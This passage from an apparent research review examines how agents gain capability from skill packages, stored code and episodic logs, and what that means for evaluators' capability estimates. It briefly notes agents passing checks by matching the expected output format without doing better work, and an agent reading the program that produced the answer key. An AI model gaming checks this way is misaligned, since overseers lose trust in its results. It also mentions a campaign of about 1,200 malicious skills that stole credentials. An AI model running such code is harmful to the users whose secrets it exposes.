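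The gains also vary by field. In this table, the normalized gains come from the average pass rates in each field.

| Field | Tasks | Without packages | With packages | Gain, points | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 | 50% |
| Media production | 5 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 24.1 | 31% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 18.9 | 27% |
| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 15.7 | 21% |
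| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 14.2 | 18% |
| Office work | 14 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 12.6 | 21% |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 | 19% |
| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 9.7 | 18% |

Software engineering and mathematics gained the least, as we would expect if packages help most where training data is thin. Difficulty alone would not produce this pattern, because agents without packages did better than average in natural science, yet packages helped most there. But Li and colleagues did not measure how much training data each field had, and the packages for some fields may have been better.

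The cybersecurity result is the most relevant to dangerous capabilities, but it comes from only seven tasks, and Li and colleagues advise treating it as descriptive. One task on detecting intrusions rose from 0% to 81.5%. If it is among the seven, as its subject suggests, it accounts for 11.6 points of the 18.9-point gain. The task is also defensive, so it provides little evidence about attacks.

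A good store can make up for a weaker model. MiniMax M2.7 with packages solved 34.9% of runs, about as many as the stronger GLM 5.1 solved without them (32.7%), and the small difference could easily be chance. GLM 5.1 with packages solved more runs than any configuration without them, including GPT-5.5.

In *FinSkillBench*, Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) found a similar reversal in investment management, where agents built portfolios, assessed risks and analysed company filings. Each answer was scored from 0 to 1. With human-written packages, GPT-4.1 rose from 0.330 to 0.735, overtaking the newer GPT-5.4, which rose from 0.430 to 0.520. The average rose from 0.366 to 0.528, excluding one model that failed every task. But the packages included financial tools and tested scripts that the other agents did not have, so the experiment can't isolate the contribution of the written procedures. The gains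 were largest in portfolio construction (0.278) and risk management (0.218), where the scripts do much of the calculation, and only 0.054 in the analysis of filings.

SkillsBench has a similar problem, as its packages contain several kinds of persisted state. In one task, agents compare the quarterly holdings that hedge funds report to the US securities regulator. No agent completed it without a package, and 68.5% of runs succeeded with one. The package explains how to make the comparison, but it also includes factual notes on the addresses for retrieving filings and the structure of the forms. In the ten tasks with the largest gains, Li and colleagues found that the packages often supplied working scripts with tested settings, or the exact file format that the checking program expected. An agent that learns the right format may pass the check without doing the underlying work any better.

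The average gain of 16.6 points also reflects how Li and colleagues chose the tasks and packages. They rejected tasks on which packages made no measurable difference, and took packages from the best quarter of those they had rated. The packages they used averaged 10.1 out of 12 for quality, compared with 6.2 for publicly available ones. An agent doing typical work with typical packages would probably gain less. They also acknowledge that the experiment had no control with irrelevant text of the same length, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from extra context.

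Pass rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks when agents were given procedures, in some cases because the package prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked, or a tool that the agent couldn't debug. The losses were small, and even the largest, 7.4 points or four of the 54 runs in each condition, could be due to chance. Very long documentation added only 0.7 points on average, compared with about 20 for short and medium-length instructions. But the long documents belonged to only five tasks, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

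### Packages that agents write before a task

An agent has to write useful procedures itself to accumulate capability from them during deployment. Otherwise, it gains capability this way only when a person writes new procedures for it.

Li and colleagues tested this in three configurations. An agent first read the task and wrote one or more packages for it, following Anthropic's official guide to writing them. It was told to prepare for this type of task without solving it. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only these packages. Pass rates were lower than with no packages, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 in Codex, and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI. Human-written packages raised pass rates in the same configurations by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

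To find out why, the researchers read the logs of a dozen runs with large differences between conditions. They identified several causes.

- Agents often ignored the packages. In 10 of 12 audited runs in Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened or mentioned them.
- Writing displaced the task. In Claude Code, both stages shared one run, and in one case the agent spent all of it on the package. It had produced a correct result along the way but left it in a temporary folder.
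- Some packages contained confident mistakes. In a task on the mass of a scanned object, the package insisted that the scan was in millimetres and supplied a script to convert the units. Both runs that used it gave a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand.

The audit doesn't fully explain the results. An unread package should leave the pass rate unchanged, yet Codex and Gemini CLI lost more than 11 points. Counting every missing run as a failure would account for only about one point of the drop in Codex and three in Gemini CLI. The scanned object is also a debatable example, because the researchers later changed the checking program to accept the millimetre reading as well.

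The clearest success in the audit came from copying details of the task. In a web development task, the agent wrote its package while it had access to the app, and listed the faulty components and the identifiers that the test would check for. The package helped with that app but would be useless for another, so this success is close to replay and gives no evidence of a general method.

In FinSkillBench, agents also had to write their own procedures, reload them and finish the task, all within 12 turns. Their average score was 0.371, compared with 0.366 for agents with no packages, a difference that chance could explain. They loaded their own documents in 97.7% of episodes, so failure to open them can't explain the lack of a clear gain. Writing the procedures doubled the median number of tokens per episode. Bek and colleagues suggest that such procedures might become useful if agents kept,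 tested and corrected them over many episodes, but did not test this.

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLearnBench*, obtained a more favourable result with 20 tasks, most adapted from SkillsBench. A model wrote a package after seeing one example of a task, such as filling in a court form, and an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used it for several versions of that task. The agent succeeded in 10.2% of cases without a package, an average of 30.4% with packages that six models had written in a single attempt, and 74.5% with human-written packages. It succeeded about as often on the new versions as on the original example, so the packages did carry over to near variants.

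The choice of tasks probably explains much of the contrast with SkillsBench. Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that the agent usually failed without a package and could solve with a human-written one. When an agent fails nine times out of ten, even an incomplete procedure can help often, with little risk of disrupting tasks the agent would have solved anyway. In the category of file organization and temperature simulation, where the agent already succeeded 16.7% of the time, packages from a single attempt lowered its success rate to 10.6%.

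### Trials, tests and revision

The agents in these experiments mostly wrote a procedure without finding out whether it worked. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, published in October, let an agent test and revise its packages before the final evaluation. This agent ran on the same model as the one that would use the packages, GPT-6 Luna, so it had no advantage in ability. It followed these steps:

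1. It runs the current package on training tasks and reads the logs to see what went wrong.
2. It writes one or two revised packages, with a prediction of what each change should fix.
3. It tests each revision on a separate set of tasks.
4. It asks an independent reviewer, a second agent that has not seen its reasoning, to reject revisions that make no real difference or that the working agent never opens.
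5. It chooses the version to continue from, or stops.

Each package could be revised up to four times. Tao and colleagues then tested the final packages on 83 tasks from SkillsBench, running each task five times. The table shows their results alongside those of the other three studies. Tasks and scoring differ between rows, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Study | No package | Agent-written in one attempt | Agent-written and revised | Human-written |
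|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, average of three configurations | 41.9 | 31.6 | Not tested | 62.8 |
| Bek and colleagues, score out of 100 | 36.6 | 37.1 | Not tested | 52.8 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 10.2 | 30.4 | 31.1 after self-review, 27.5 with a teacher | 74.5 |
| Tao and colleagues | 45.5 | 42.9 | 60.7 | 56.4 |

Tao and colleagues also found that agents did slightly worse with packages written in one attempt than with no package, even with a newer model. With revised packages, they scored 15.2 points higher than with no package. The process addresses each of the problems in Li and colleagues' audit. The agent revises the short description as well as the instructions, which makes the package less likely to go unread. It writes the package before the task begins, and it can discover a mistaken assumption about units during the trials.

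The lead over human-written packages is less secure. It is 18 runs out of 415, and 13 of those come from the five mathematics tasks, where the revised packages scored 92% and the human-written ones 40%. Human-written packages still did better in natural science, finance and cybersecurity. However, the revised packages also led overall when Tao and colleagues repeated the comparison with an older model (66.5% against 61.2%) and with a different harness (56.9% against 53.3%).

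For each training task, the revising agent could read the tests and a reference solution, feedback that an agent at work would rarely have. One task was to export the parts of a three-dimensional scene as separate files. The initial package failed every time because agents assigned shapes to the wrong parts. The revising agent found the correct rule, that each shape belongs to its nearest named group, in the program that had generated the official answers. It added the rule and a script to the package, which then passed all five test runs. The rule applies to other scenes, but Tao and colleagues do not explain how much the training tasks differed from the test tasks, so it is unclear how far these procedures transfer.

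Even so, some results are a problem for inability arguments. The agent never succeeded on 19 tasks, either without a package or with a human-written one. With revised packages, it succeeded in 30.5% of runs on those tasks. With packages written in one attempt, it succeeded in only 1.1%, so luck can't explain much of the improvement. An evaluator who had tried the model alone and then with the best available human instructions would have concluded that it could not do these tasks.

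More revision also helped. On a subset of tasks, the pass rate was 12.5% with no package, 47.5% after one revision and 82.5% after eight. Tao and colleagues chose this subset because revision had already worked well there, so the figures exaggerate the typical benefit. Even so, an evaluator who allows only a few revisions may underestimate what more would achieve.

Cybersecurity was an exception. GPT-6 Luna solved 51.4% of runs in that field both with no package and with revised packages, compared with 68.6% with human-written ones. The field had only seven tasks, so this is weak evidence that agents can't write useful security procedures. In the other harness, the solve rate with revised packages was 68.6%, slightly higher than with human-written ones.

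The revising agent's method is also a learned procedure, and Tao and colleagues had the agent improve it in the same way. The original method tended to accept revisions that scored no better than their predecessors. The agent added a rule to accept such a revision only if the logs showed progress on the failure it was meant to fix. Packages reached 55.9% with the original method and 60.7% with the improved one. Improving the method used about the same resources as revising eleven packages, and the agent could then use the new method for every later package. An agent with such a procedure in its store could therefore get better at writing other procedures while its weights stay fixed.

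Feedback does not always produce better procedures. Zhong and colleagues gave some models a teacher that could see the human-written package and offered hints after each failure. With up to two rounds of hints, the resulting packages averaged 27.5%, slightly worse than those from a single attempt. The hints made the packages more complete, but the working agent opened fewer of them. In a longer test on three office tasks, success rose steadily over four rounds with the teacher, but rose briefly and then fell sharply when the model reviewed only its own work. Zhong and colleagues conclude that revision needs new outside information, although three tasks with one model are weak evidence.

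Whether a deployed agent can accumulate procedures in this way depends on the feedback it gets from its work. The sales agent can check its totals against the ledger, but it has no similar test for whether its explanation of a bad month is right. Tao and colleagues limit their method to fields where a program can reliably score the result. Many harmful tasks would also meet this condition. For example, an attempt to break into a computer system usually has a clear outcome.

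### Procedures written by another model

An agent can also gain capability from another agent's experience, because a procedure written in words can be used by a different model. Fang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Memp* with models that are now old. They had GPT-4o turn records of successful tasks into procedures and gave these to the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents plan trips, the smaller model completed 5% more tasks and needed 1.6 fewer steps on average. It made similar gains on simulated household chores. The paper does not report how well the smaller model did with procedures it wrote itself, so it may not have needed a stronger model to write them.

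With short written procedures, GPT-4o planned trips in about two fewer steps, but its score for meeting hard constraints fell from 12.9 to 5.5. A general procedure may lead an agent to pay less attention to the requirements of a particular trip.

SkillLearnBench provides newer evidence from six models that each wrote packages for the same agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The averages below cover all four package-writing methods that Zhong and colleagues tried.

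| Model that wrote the packages | Success of the agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.7% |

The smallest model in each family wrote the least useful packages, but the largest did no better than the middle one. Haiku's packages still more than doubled the success of an agent running on a stronger model. Perhaps the agent mainly lacked information about the task, which even a small model could write down after studying an example.

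An operator who replaces an agent's model can therefore keep its procedures, and the new model may benefit from them immediately. Procedures also spread between operators. Li and colleagues counted about two million packages in public repositories, marketplaces and partners' collections, though some appear in more than one place. A similar count in January 2026 found 37,000. To assess what an agent could do with a well-filled store, evaluators therefore have to consider the procedures it could download as well as those it could write. Most public packages are of modest quality, however, which limits how much a random one would add.

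## Reusable code

The experiments with skill packages don't separate the benefit of reading instructions from the benefit of running code. Other researchers have studied agents that store programs, and some have compared programs directly with written advice.

A code library is a collection of programs an agent has stored for later use. The sales agent's library might have one function that fetches a month's orders and another that fetches the matching ledger entries. The reconciliation script calls both. The agent could investigate a gap over a whole quarter by writing a new function that runs the script once for each month.

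### How a library grows

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built an agent that plays Minecraft by writing JavaScript functions. Its library grows in a cycle:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's situation, such as making a stone shovel.
2. It writes a function for the task. The prompt asks for generic code, because later functions will build on it.
3. The harness runs the function in the game and returns any errors and feedback, for instance that the agent needs two more planks. GPT-4 then revises the code, and gives up on the task for the time being after four rounds.
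4. A second instance of GPT-4 checks whether the agent has completed the task.
5. If it has, the harness stores the function under a short description.
6. For the next task, the harness retrieves the five functions whose descriptions best match the plan, and GPT-4 can call them from new code.

The check in step 4 keeps many faulty functions out of the library. Without it, the agent discovered 73% fewer kinds of item, although some of this loss is probably because the agent also uses the check to decide when to move on.

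A library can build on itself through composition, in which new functions call old ones. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent skills, defines a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy that chooses actions, a condition for when it has finished, and an interface through which other programs can call it. The calling program needs the finishing condition to determine when to resume.

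### How code differs from written advice

An ordinary program does the same thing every time it runs with the same inputs and surroundings. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of this in agents that write programs to control simulated robots. Each agent wrote a program, received a report on how the program performed in four practice scenes, and revised it in a fresh session. The researchers then tested the programs in ten new scenes. In two of the five tasks, fitting a gear onto a peg and inserting a USB-C plug, a program usually worked in all ten scenes or in none.

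A faulty program repeats its mistake until someone corrects it, so a single repair can turn consistent failure into consistent success. GPT-6 Sol's first programs for inserting the plug never worked. After one revision the success rate was 40%, and after two it was 100%. These are the best scores each run had reached by that round, so they may slightly overstate performance in the later rounds. An evaluator who tested only the first programs would still have concluded that the model couldn't do a task it managed after two revisions.

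Stored code also moves work out of the model. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) compares agents updating a customer's billing and shipping addresses on a shopping website. An agent with no stored skills reached its 50-step limit without finishing. One with written instructions took 27 steps, and one with stored programs took 4. Suppose each step has an independent 98% chance of going right and the agent can't recover from a mistake. The chance of success is then $0.98^{27}$, or 58%, with written instructions and $0.98^{4}$, or 92%, with programs. Real agents can often recover, but the calculation shows why shorter sequences help.

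A model can also run code that it could not have written. *Odyssey* (2024) describes another Minecraft agent. Without the agent's skill library, a model with 8 billion parameters was largely unable to produce working code.

However, a library doesn't make all models equally capable. Chen and colleagues gave every model the same robot skills, including scripts from human-written solutions. Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra mostly reused this code, with only 4–7% new lines in their first programs. After two revisions, they succeeded in 44–48% of trials. With its reasoning budget at the highest setting tested, Claude Opus 5 wrote 24% new lines, and its success rate rose from 45% to 74%. Chen and colleagues conclude that weaker models stay within the expert code, while stronger ones build on it. The new lines may not have caused the improvement, since a model that is good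 at repairing programs may also be more likely to write its own code.

### Voyager without its library

Wang, Xie and colleagues removed Voyager's library to test how much it contributed. They also put the agent in a new Minecraft world with no possessions and gave it four unfamiliar tasks. The table shows how many of three attempts succeeded within 50 rounds of prompting, and the average number of rounds. AutoGPT is another agent, which the researchers rebuilt for Minecraft using GPT-4.

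| Task | Voyager, no library | Voyager with library | AutoGPT | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 2 of 3, 36 rounds | 3 of 3, 19 rounds | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3, 39 rounds |
| Golden sword | 3 of 3, 30 rounds | 3 of 3, 18 rounds | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3, 30 rounds |
| Lava bucket | 3 of 3, 27 rounds | 3 of 3, 21 rounds | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Compass | 3 of 3, 26 rounds | 3 of 3, 18 rounds | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3, 30 rounds |

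For Voyager, the library mainly saved time. The agent succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without it and in all 12 with it. But if the limit had been 25 rounds instead of 50, the library might have determined whether many of these attempts succeeded, because the average number of rounds was always above 25 without it and always below 25 with it. Adding the library to AutoGPT raised its successes from none to 4 of 12. Voyager still did much better without any library than AutoGPT did with one, so the rest of Voyager's harness contributed more.

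In the original world, the library made no clear difference to how quickly the agent made wooden and stone tools. The agent reached iron tools after 21 rounds on average with the library and 29 without it. It made a diamond tool in one of three attempts with the library and in none without it, which could easily be chance. Without the library, the agent tended to stop finding new kinds of item in the later stages. These results fit the idea that composition matters most when a task depends on many earlier ones, but three attempts per condition are too few to establish it.

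### A stored solver for the Game of 24

The largest measured gain from stored code comes from the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one solution is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). Each puzzle has at most 7,680 possible expressions (24 orders of the numbers, 64 choices of operators and 5 ways to place the brackets). Language models of 2024 often made mistakes when they searched these without running code, but a short program can try them all almost instantly.

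*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) gave models 100 of these puzzles in sequence, along with a memory that each model edited itself. Each model had to decide what to keep without ever seeing the correct answers.

| Condition | GPT-4o, puzzles solved of 100 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, puzzles solved of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 10 | 12 |
| Detailed instructions and Python, empty memory | 19 | 10 |
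| Similar past answers, unedited | 6 | 11 |
| Memory edited after each puzzle | 93 | 14 |
| Memory edited before each puzzle, using similar past answers | 99 | 14 |

Early in the sequence, GPT-4o wrote a Python program that tried every combination. It saved the program and used nearly the same code for the remaining puzzles. Its normalized gain over an empty memory was 80/81, or 99%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the same instructions and could also run Python, but it kept doing the arithmetic by hand and never stored a general solver. This contrast is good evidence that the solver caused GPT-4o's improvement, although removing only the solver from the finished memory would be a more direct test.

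GPT-4o could write the solver from the start, since it did so without help. Storing the program turned something the model did occasionally into something it did almost every time. Evaluators could have discovered this ability without giving the model any memory, by asking it for a program or allowing many attempts.

The comparison with an empty memory also matters in a second task, in which models insert the missing operators into equations. GPT-4o solved 50% with a simple prompt, 88% with detailed instructions, Python and an empty memory, and 99–100% with an edited memory, so most of its gain came from the instructions and the permission to run code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained mostly from the memory, solving 45% with a simple prompt, 56% with an empty memory and 98–100% with an edited one.

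### Programs and text on the same websites

Wang, Gandhi and colleagues compared the two forms of memory more directly. They tested three agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. One agent had no stored skills, one wrote down procedures as text, and one turned its successful actions into programs. For instance, after finding a shop's reviews that contained the word "satisfied", the third agent could write a function that searches the reviews for any word.

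Before storing a function, the harness tested it on the original task. It replaced the matching clicks with a call to the function and removed any actions after the last such call, so the agent had to finish the task from there and could not repeat an answer it already knew. A function entered the library only if a model judged the task successful, the agent had used the function, and the function calls had changed the page. The agent stored new functions after 15.6% of turns, while the text agent, whose procedures did not have to pass such a test, added new ones after 31.4%.

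The table gives success rates. For the longer tasks, which combine several jobs, it gives the average share of checkpoints that the agent passed.

| Test | No stored skills | Text | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, all tasks | 32.7% | 36.3% | 40.4% |
| Longer tasks, shop | 41.7% | 68.3% | 100% |
| Longer tasks, map | 40.0% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Longer tasks, software development | 33.3% | 50.0% | 55.0% |
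| Real shopping site | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Real forum | 40.0% | 56.7% | 76.7% |
| Real map site | 63.3% | 100% | 93.3% |

On WebArena, agents with skills stored as programs beat agents with no skills by 7.7 percentage points and agents with skills stored as text by 4.1. The paper's headline figures of 23.5% and 11.3% are the same gains in relative terms. The lead was larger on the longer tasks, but Wang, Gandhi and colleagues wrote those tasks to show where programs help, with many repeated steps.

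Programs had two advantages over text in this experiment, since the harness tested them before storing them and the agent could run them directly. To separate the two, the researchers tried four versions on the shopping site:

| What the agent had | Success |
|---|---|
| Untested text to read | 32.6% |
| Tested programs to read but not run | 36.4% |
| Tested programs, rewritten as text | 39.0% |
| Tested programs to run | 40.1% |

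Tested text scored 6.4 points higher than untested text, and letting the agent run the programs added another 1.1 points. That second gain is too small to be sure of. It is roughly two tasks if the shopping site accounts for about a fifth of the benchmark, and the agent with untested text scored 34.8% on the same site in the main comparison, 2.2 points above its score here. Testing seems to matter more than how the agent stores a skill. But the tested text had started as programs, which are easier to test automatically and may also be more concise. In the paper's examples, the text skills mixed separate jobs, such as searching for a product and adding it to a wish list.

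### Scripts, tools and stored harnesses

Skill packages can combine written instructions with code, but most public ones may contain no code. *SkillScriptBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 35,554 packages on GitHub and found source files in the scripts folders of 4,981, or 14%, though some of the others may keep code elsewhere. *CODESKILL* (2026) stores only written instructions because its programming environments already provide the tools. A "skill" may therefore be entirely text in one experiment and rely mainly on a script in another.

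Liu, Li and colleagues also tested how well models maintain packages whose scripts and instructions can fail separately. For example, the instructions might give a command with an option that a working script doesn't support. The researchers prepared four versions of each of 50 packages: one correct, one with faulty instructions, one with faulty scripts, and one with both faults. On average, four models with access to the whole package repaired 57% of the script faults but only 27% of the instruction faults. Models that could edit only the instructions also repaired 27% of the instruction faults, but could not repair any script faults.

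Models with full access, including to the scripts, damaged correct packages more often than models that could edit only the instructions. An agent that maintains its own library could break working code in the same way. The researchers reduced this problem by restricting script edits to relevant lines, which they identified from each program's structure. Across all the faulty packages, including a further 150 tasks, this raised successful repairs from 54.8% to 76.7%. Since the benchmark measures repair, it doesn't show how much of a package's benefit comes from its scripts.

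An agent that can call its own stored function has in effect built itself a new tool. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues' web agent adds each tested function to its list of possible actions, next to clicking and typing. *TalentRL* (2026) classifies the systems LATM and CRAFT, along with Voyager, as executable memory. Hu and colleagues extend the category to interfaces to outside services, including those that use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data.

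*SIGIL* (2026) goes further and turns a written procedure into a complete harness. A model translates the procedure into a list of typed instructions. Some use code to calculate, observe or act, some leave a judgement to the model, and some give the agent a limited subtask to organize for itself. The system checks this list and then converts it into a program by fixed rules. In the sales agent's tracing procedure, code could find the day on which the totals diverge and list the refunds, and the model could decide whether a refund explains the gap. The program would fix the order of the steps, so the model could no longer skip one.

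State stored as code is not necessarily a capability. *User as Code* (2026) represents information about the user in Python, so a ban on executable state could also remove personalization.

### Changed interfaces and large libraries

Code often depends on details of the environment it was written for. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues' agent learned a function that sorted products through a drop-down menu on the benchmark's shopping site. The function did not work on the retailer Target's website, where sorting opens a sidebar. The agent usually recognized such mismatches and rarely called the outdated functions, and its general search function still worked. Letting it revise its programs on the three real sites slightly reduced the number of steps but did not change its success rate on any of them.

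As with skill packages, an agent may fail to find a function or choose not to use it. Voyager retrieves only five functions at a time, so it may have to write a function again if the existing one ranks sixth. The web agent lists its functions in the context window, and the list takes up more space as the library grows. The agent did not always use a new function, even on the task it came from, because it could choose from many sequences of actions. The researchers had to force it to use new functions during testing.

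Sharing code between agents is also risky because a downloaded script may run with the agent's permissions. Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign that placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a large marketplace and stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

### Comparing code with written procedures

A solver for one kind of puzzle rarely helps with another kind of problem. Memory helped GPT-4o a lot in the Game of 24, where it had stored code, but not on professional-level multiple-choice questions, where its score fell from 53.2% to 51.2% in engineering and from 75.6% to 75.2% in physics. With the same kind of memory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 61.2% to 67.6% in engineering and from 74.0% to 82.0% in physics. It had stored short written guides to the principles involved, which may have helped with similar questions.

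*Metis* (2026) compares text and code built from identical experience in AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. Code made the agent more efficient when it ran, but text took far fewer resources to create and carried over more reliably to unseen tasks. The paper attributes the better transfer to a model's ability to reinterpret written advice when a task changes, whereas a program repeats fixed behaviour. On real websites, programs did better than text on the shop and the forum and slightly worse on the map service. But that test had only ten queries per site, and the new sites did much the same jobs as the old ones.

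Code alone solves only part of many tasks. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* argues that handing steps to a program makes their execution more reliable but doesn't tell the agent how to divide up the task or which steps must come first. For example, the sales agent's script can list the days that don't match, but the agent still needs to know what to investigate next.

The evidence therefore shows larger gains from code than from written procedures only when a program can compute the answer or the agent has to repeat a fixed sequence of actions. These gains were measured on older models. A newer model might write a Game of 24 solver on its first attempt, so a stored copy would add little. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that saved programs still help current models on harder tasks, where even a strong model needs several attempts to write one that works.

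## Episodic logs and what can be distilled from them

Many of the procedures and programs in the previous sections came from an agent's episodic logs, its records of earlier work. An agent can benefit from such a log in two ways. It can reread the log as a worked example when a similar task comes up. A model can also distil the log into shorter facts, procedures or code. (Researchers use the same word for training one model on another's outputs, which is a different process.)

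A worked example in a log helps an agent only while the log exists and the agent can find it. Material distilled from the log still works after an operator deletes the log. If the operator deletes only the distilled material, a model can distil the log again.

### Logs as worked examples

Suppose the sales agent's totals disagree with the ledger in July, and the harness loads the log of the failed March run into the context window. The log shows which queries the agent ran, what the database returned and where the run went wrong. The model can reuse a query that worked, avoid one that failed, and compare July's output with March's. The log also contains March's dates, file names and failed attempts, and the model has to determine which still apply.

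*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such detail helps with unfamiliar work. GPT-5-mini attempted tasks from six programming benchmarks, and the researchers turned the records of these attempts into four memory formats. For each new task, the harness loaded the three closest memories from other benchmarks. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The table gives the average across all six benchmarks and the scores for the two where full logs hurt performance: TerminalBench2, which tests command-line work, and MLGym-Bench, which tests machine-learning research.

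| Format | Contents | Average | TerminalBench2 | MLGym-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing | 0.523 | 0.315 | 0.667 |
| Trajectory | Every command and its result, without the model's reasoning | 0.534 | 0.270 | 0.583 |
| Workflow | A goal and the reusable actions that achieve it | 0.538 | 0.348 | 0.583 |
| Summary | An account of the attempt and why it succeeded or failed | 0.546 | 0.371 | 0.667 |
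| Insight | A general lesson, without file names or similar details | 0.560 | 0.360 | 0.750 |

The averages correspond to 257 of 491 tasks solved without memory, 262 with trajectories, 264 with workflows, 268 with summaries and 275 with insights. Neighbouring formats differ by only two to seven tasks, so their order could be due to chance. The advantage of insights over no memory is more convincing, because two other models also improved with insights, by 2.6 and 1.8 percentage points. The losses from trajectories are also small. Judging by the scores, the agent solved four fewer of the 89 tasks on TerminalBench2 and one fewer of the 12 on MLGym-Bench.

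One failed attempt shows how a log can cause such losses. The harness had loaded the log of a house-price prediction task, in which a command failed because the installed library did not accept one of its options. The agent used the log to guide its first steps, followed the commands too closely and ran into an error itself. In another example, the agent succeeded after receiving a general lesson from the same benchmark, which was to read how the evaluation works before changing anything and to adapt to changes in the library. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of programming tasks. Languages, file layouts and software versions differ, so a command that suited one task may be wrong for the next. They also describe an agent that tried to apply a method of writing files in R to a C++ project.

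General lessons avoid much of this risk because they leave out the commands. When GPT-5 classified how insights had helped on tasks the agent failed without them, specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the benefit. Most of it came from working habits, such as checking the required output format or testing a small change before making the next. In one case, a lesson about writing quick tests, learned from short programming exercises, helped the agent repair the web framework Django. The model had already written such tests in the work that produced the lesson, so the lesson mainly changed what it did by default.

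The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of format, because the harness searched for trajectories by comparing task descriptions but searched for the other formats using a plan that the model had written for the new task. To hold the format constant, Kim and colleagues divided the insights by how easily a model could guess the original task from them. On three benchmarks, the least specific 30% gave an average score of 0.534 and the most specific 30% gave 0.523. The difference is in the expected direction but small.

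### Logs of similar tasks

Full logs help much more when the old and new tasks are alike. *Learning How to Remember* (Liang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested them in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores such as examining an alarm clock under a desk lamp. With logs of similar chores in its context window, Qwen3-8B raised its success rate from 55.0% to 67.1% in familiar rooms and from 56.3% to 72.4% in new ones. All the chores belong to six types, so a log often contains a sequence of actions that the model can repeat with different objects. In ScienceWorld, where tasks range from testing electrical conductivity to genetic experiments, logs lowered the same model's average score from 19.2 to 17.6.

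Liang and colleagues' system, MCMA, stores each experience at three levels of detail, from the raw log to an abstract script. It supplies detailed memories for tasks that resemble earlier ones and abstract memories for tasks that don't. They tested the reasoning behind this rule by using memories from ALFWorld in BabyAI, a game in which the agent moves around a grid. Detailed memories lowered the success rate from 16.7% to 13.5%, while abstract ones raised it to 17.7%. However, the percentages match a test of 96 tasks, in which case the agent completed only three fewer tasks with detailed memories and one more with abstract ones.

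*MemTransfer* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) controlled the similarity more closely. A model that reads both images and text guided a simulated robot through 100 tasks in a warehouse, such as finding an item and returning to the start. The logs were demonstrations of near-optimal routes that a planning program had calculated from a complete map, which the model did not have. The researchers gave the model these demonstrations in several forms and varied the conditions under which it had to use them.

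| Memory | Original start, one demonstration | New start, one demonstration | New start, four demonstrations | Blocked route, four demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent steps only | 15.2% | 22.3% | 22.3% | 10.0% |
| Whole log | 95.3% | 46.7% | 48.0% | 28.0% |
| Matching part of a log | 100.0% | 51.7% | 66.0% | 37.0% |
| Summary of locations and routes | 43.0% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 17.3% |
| General navigation knowledge | 15.0% | 19.7% | 17.0% | 4.3% |

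In the "matching part" condition, the harness found the stored image most similar to the robot's current view and supplied up to six actions that had followed it. From the original starting point, the agent only had to repeat the recorded route, and it always succeeded. From a new starting point, the success rate with either kind of log fell by about half, but it was still slightly higher than with the summary, since the warehouse and the targets were the same. Success with the summary barely changed, probably because the items had not moved. The agent without demonstrations did better from the new start, so the summary's advantage over no demonstrations narrowed from 27.8 to 22.0 points. The summary caught up with the logs only when the demonstration had started in a distant aisle, where the success rate was 45.7% with the summary and 43.0% with the matching part of a log.

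When the model had the matching images but not the recorded actions, success from the original starting point fell from 100% to 49%. The actions came from the planning program, so the log let the model follow routes that it could rarely find by itself. An agent's own logs would contain more detours and mistakes, and would probably help less.

When the researchers blocked a passage, the agent kept 56–58% of its earlier success with either kind of log but only 39% with the summary. A summary that still works from a new starting point can therefore work poorly after the building changes. Extra logs helped mainly when the harness could choose among them. Going from one demonstration per task to four added 14.3 points for matching parts and at most 1.3 points for any other form tested.

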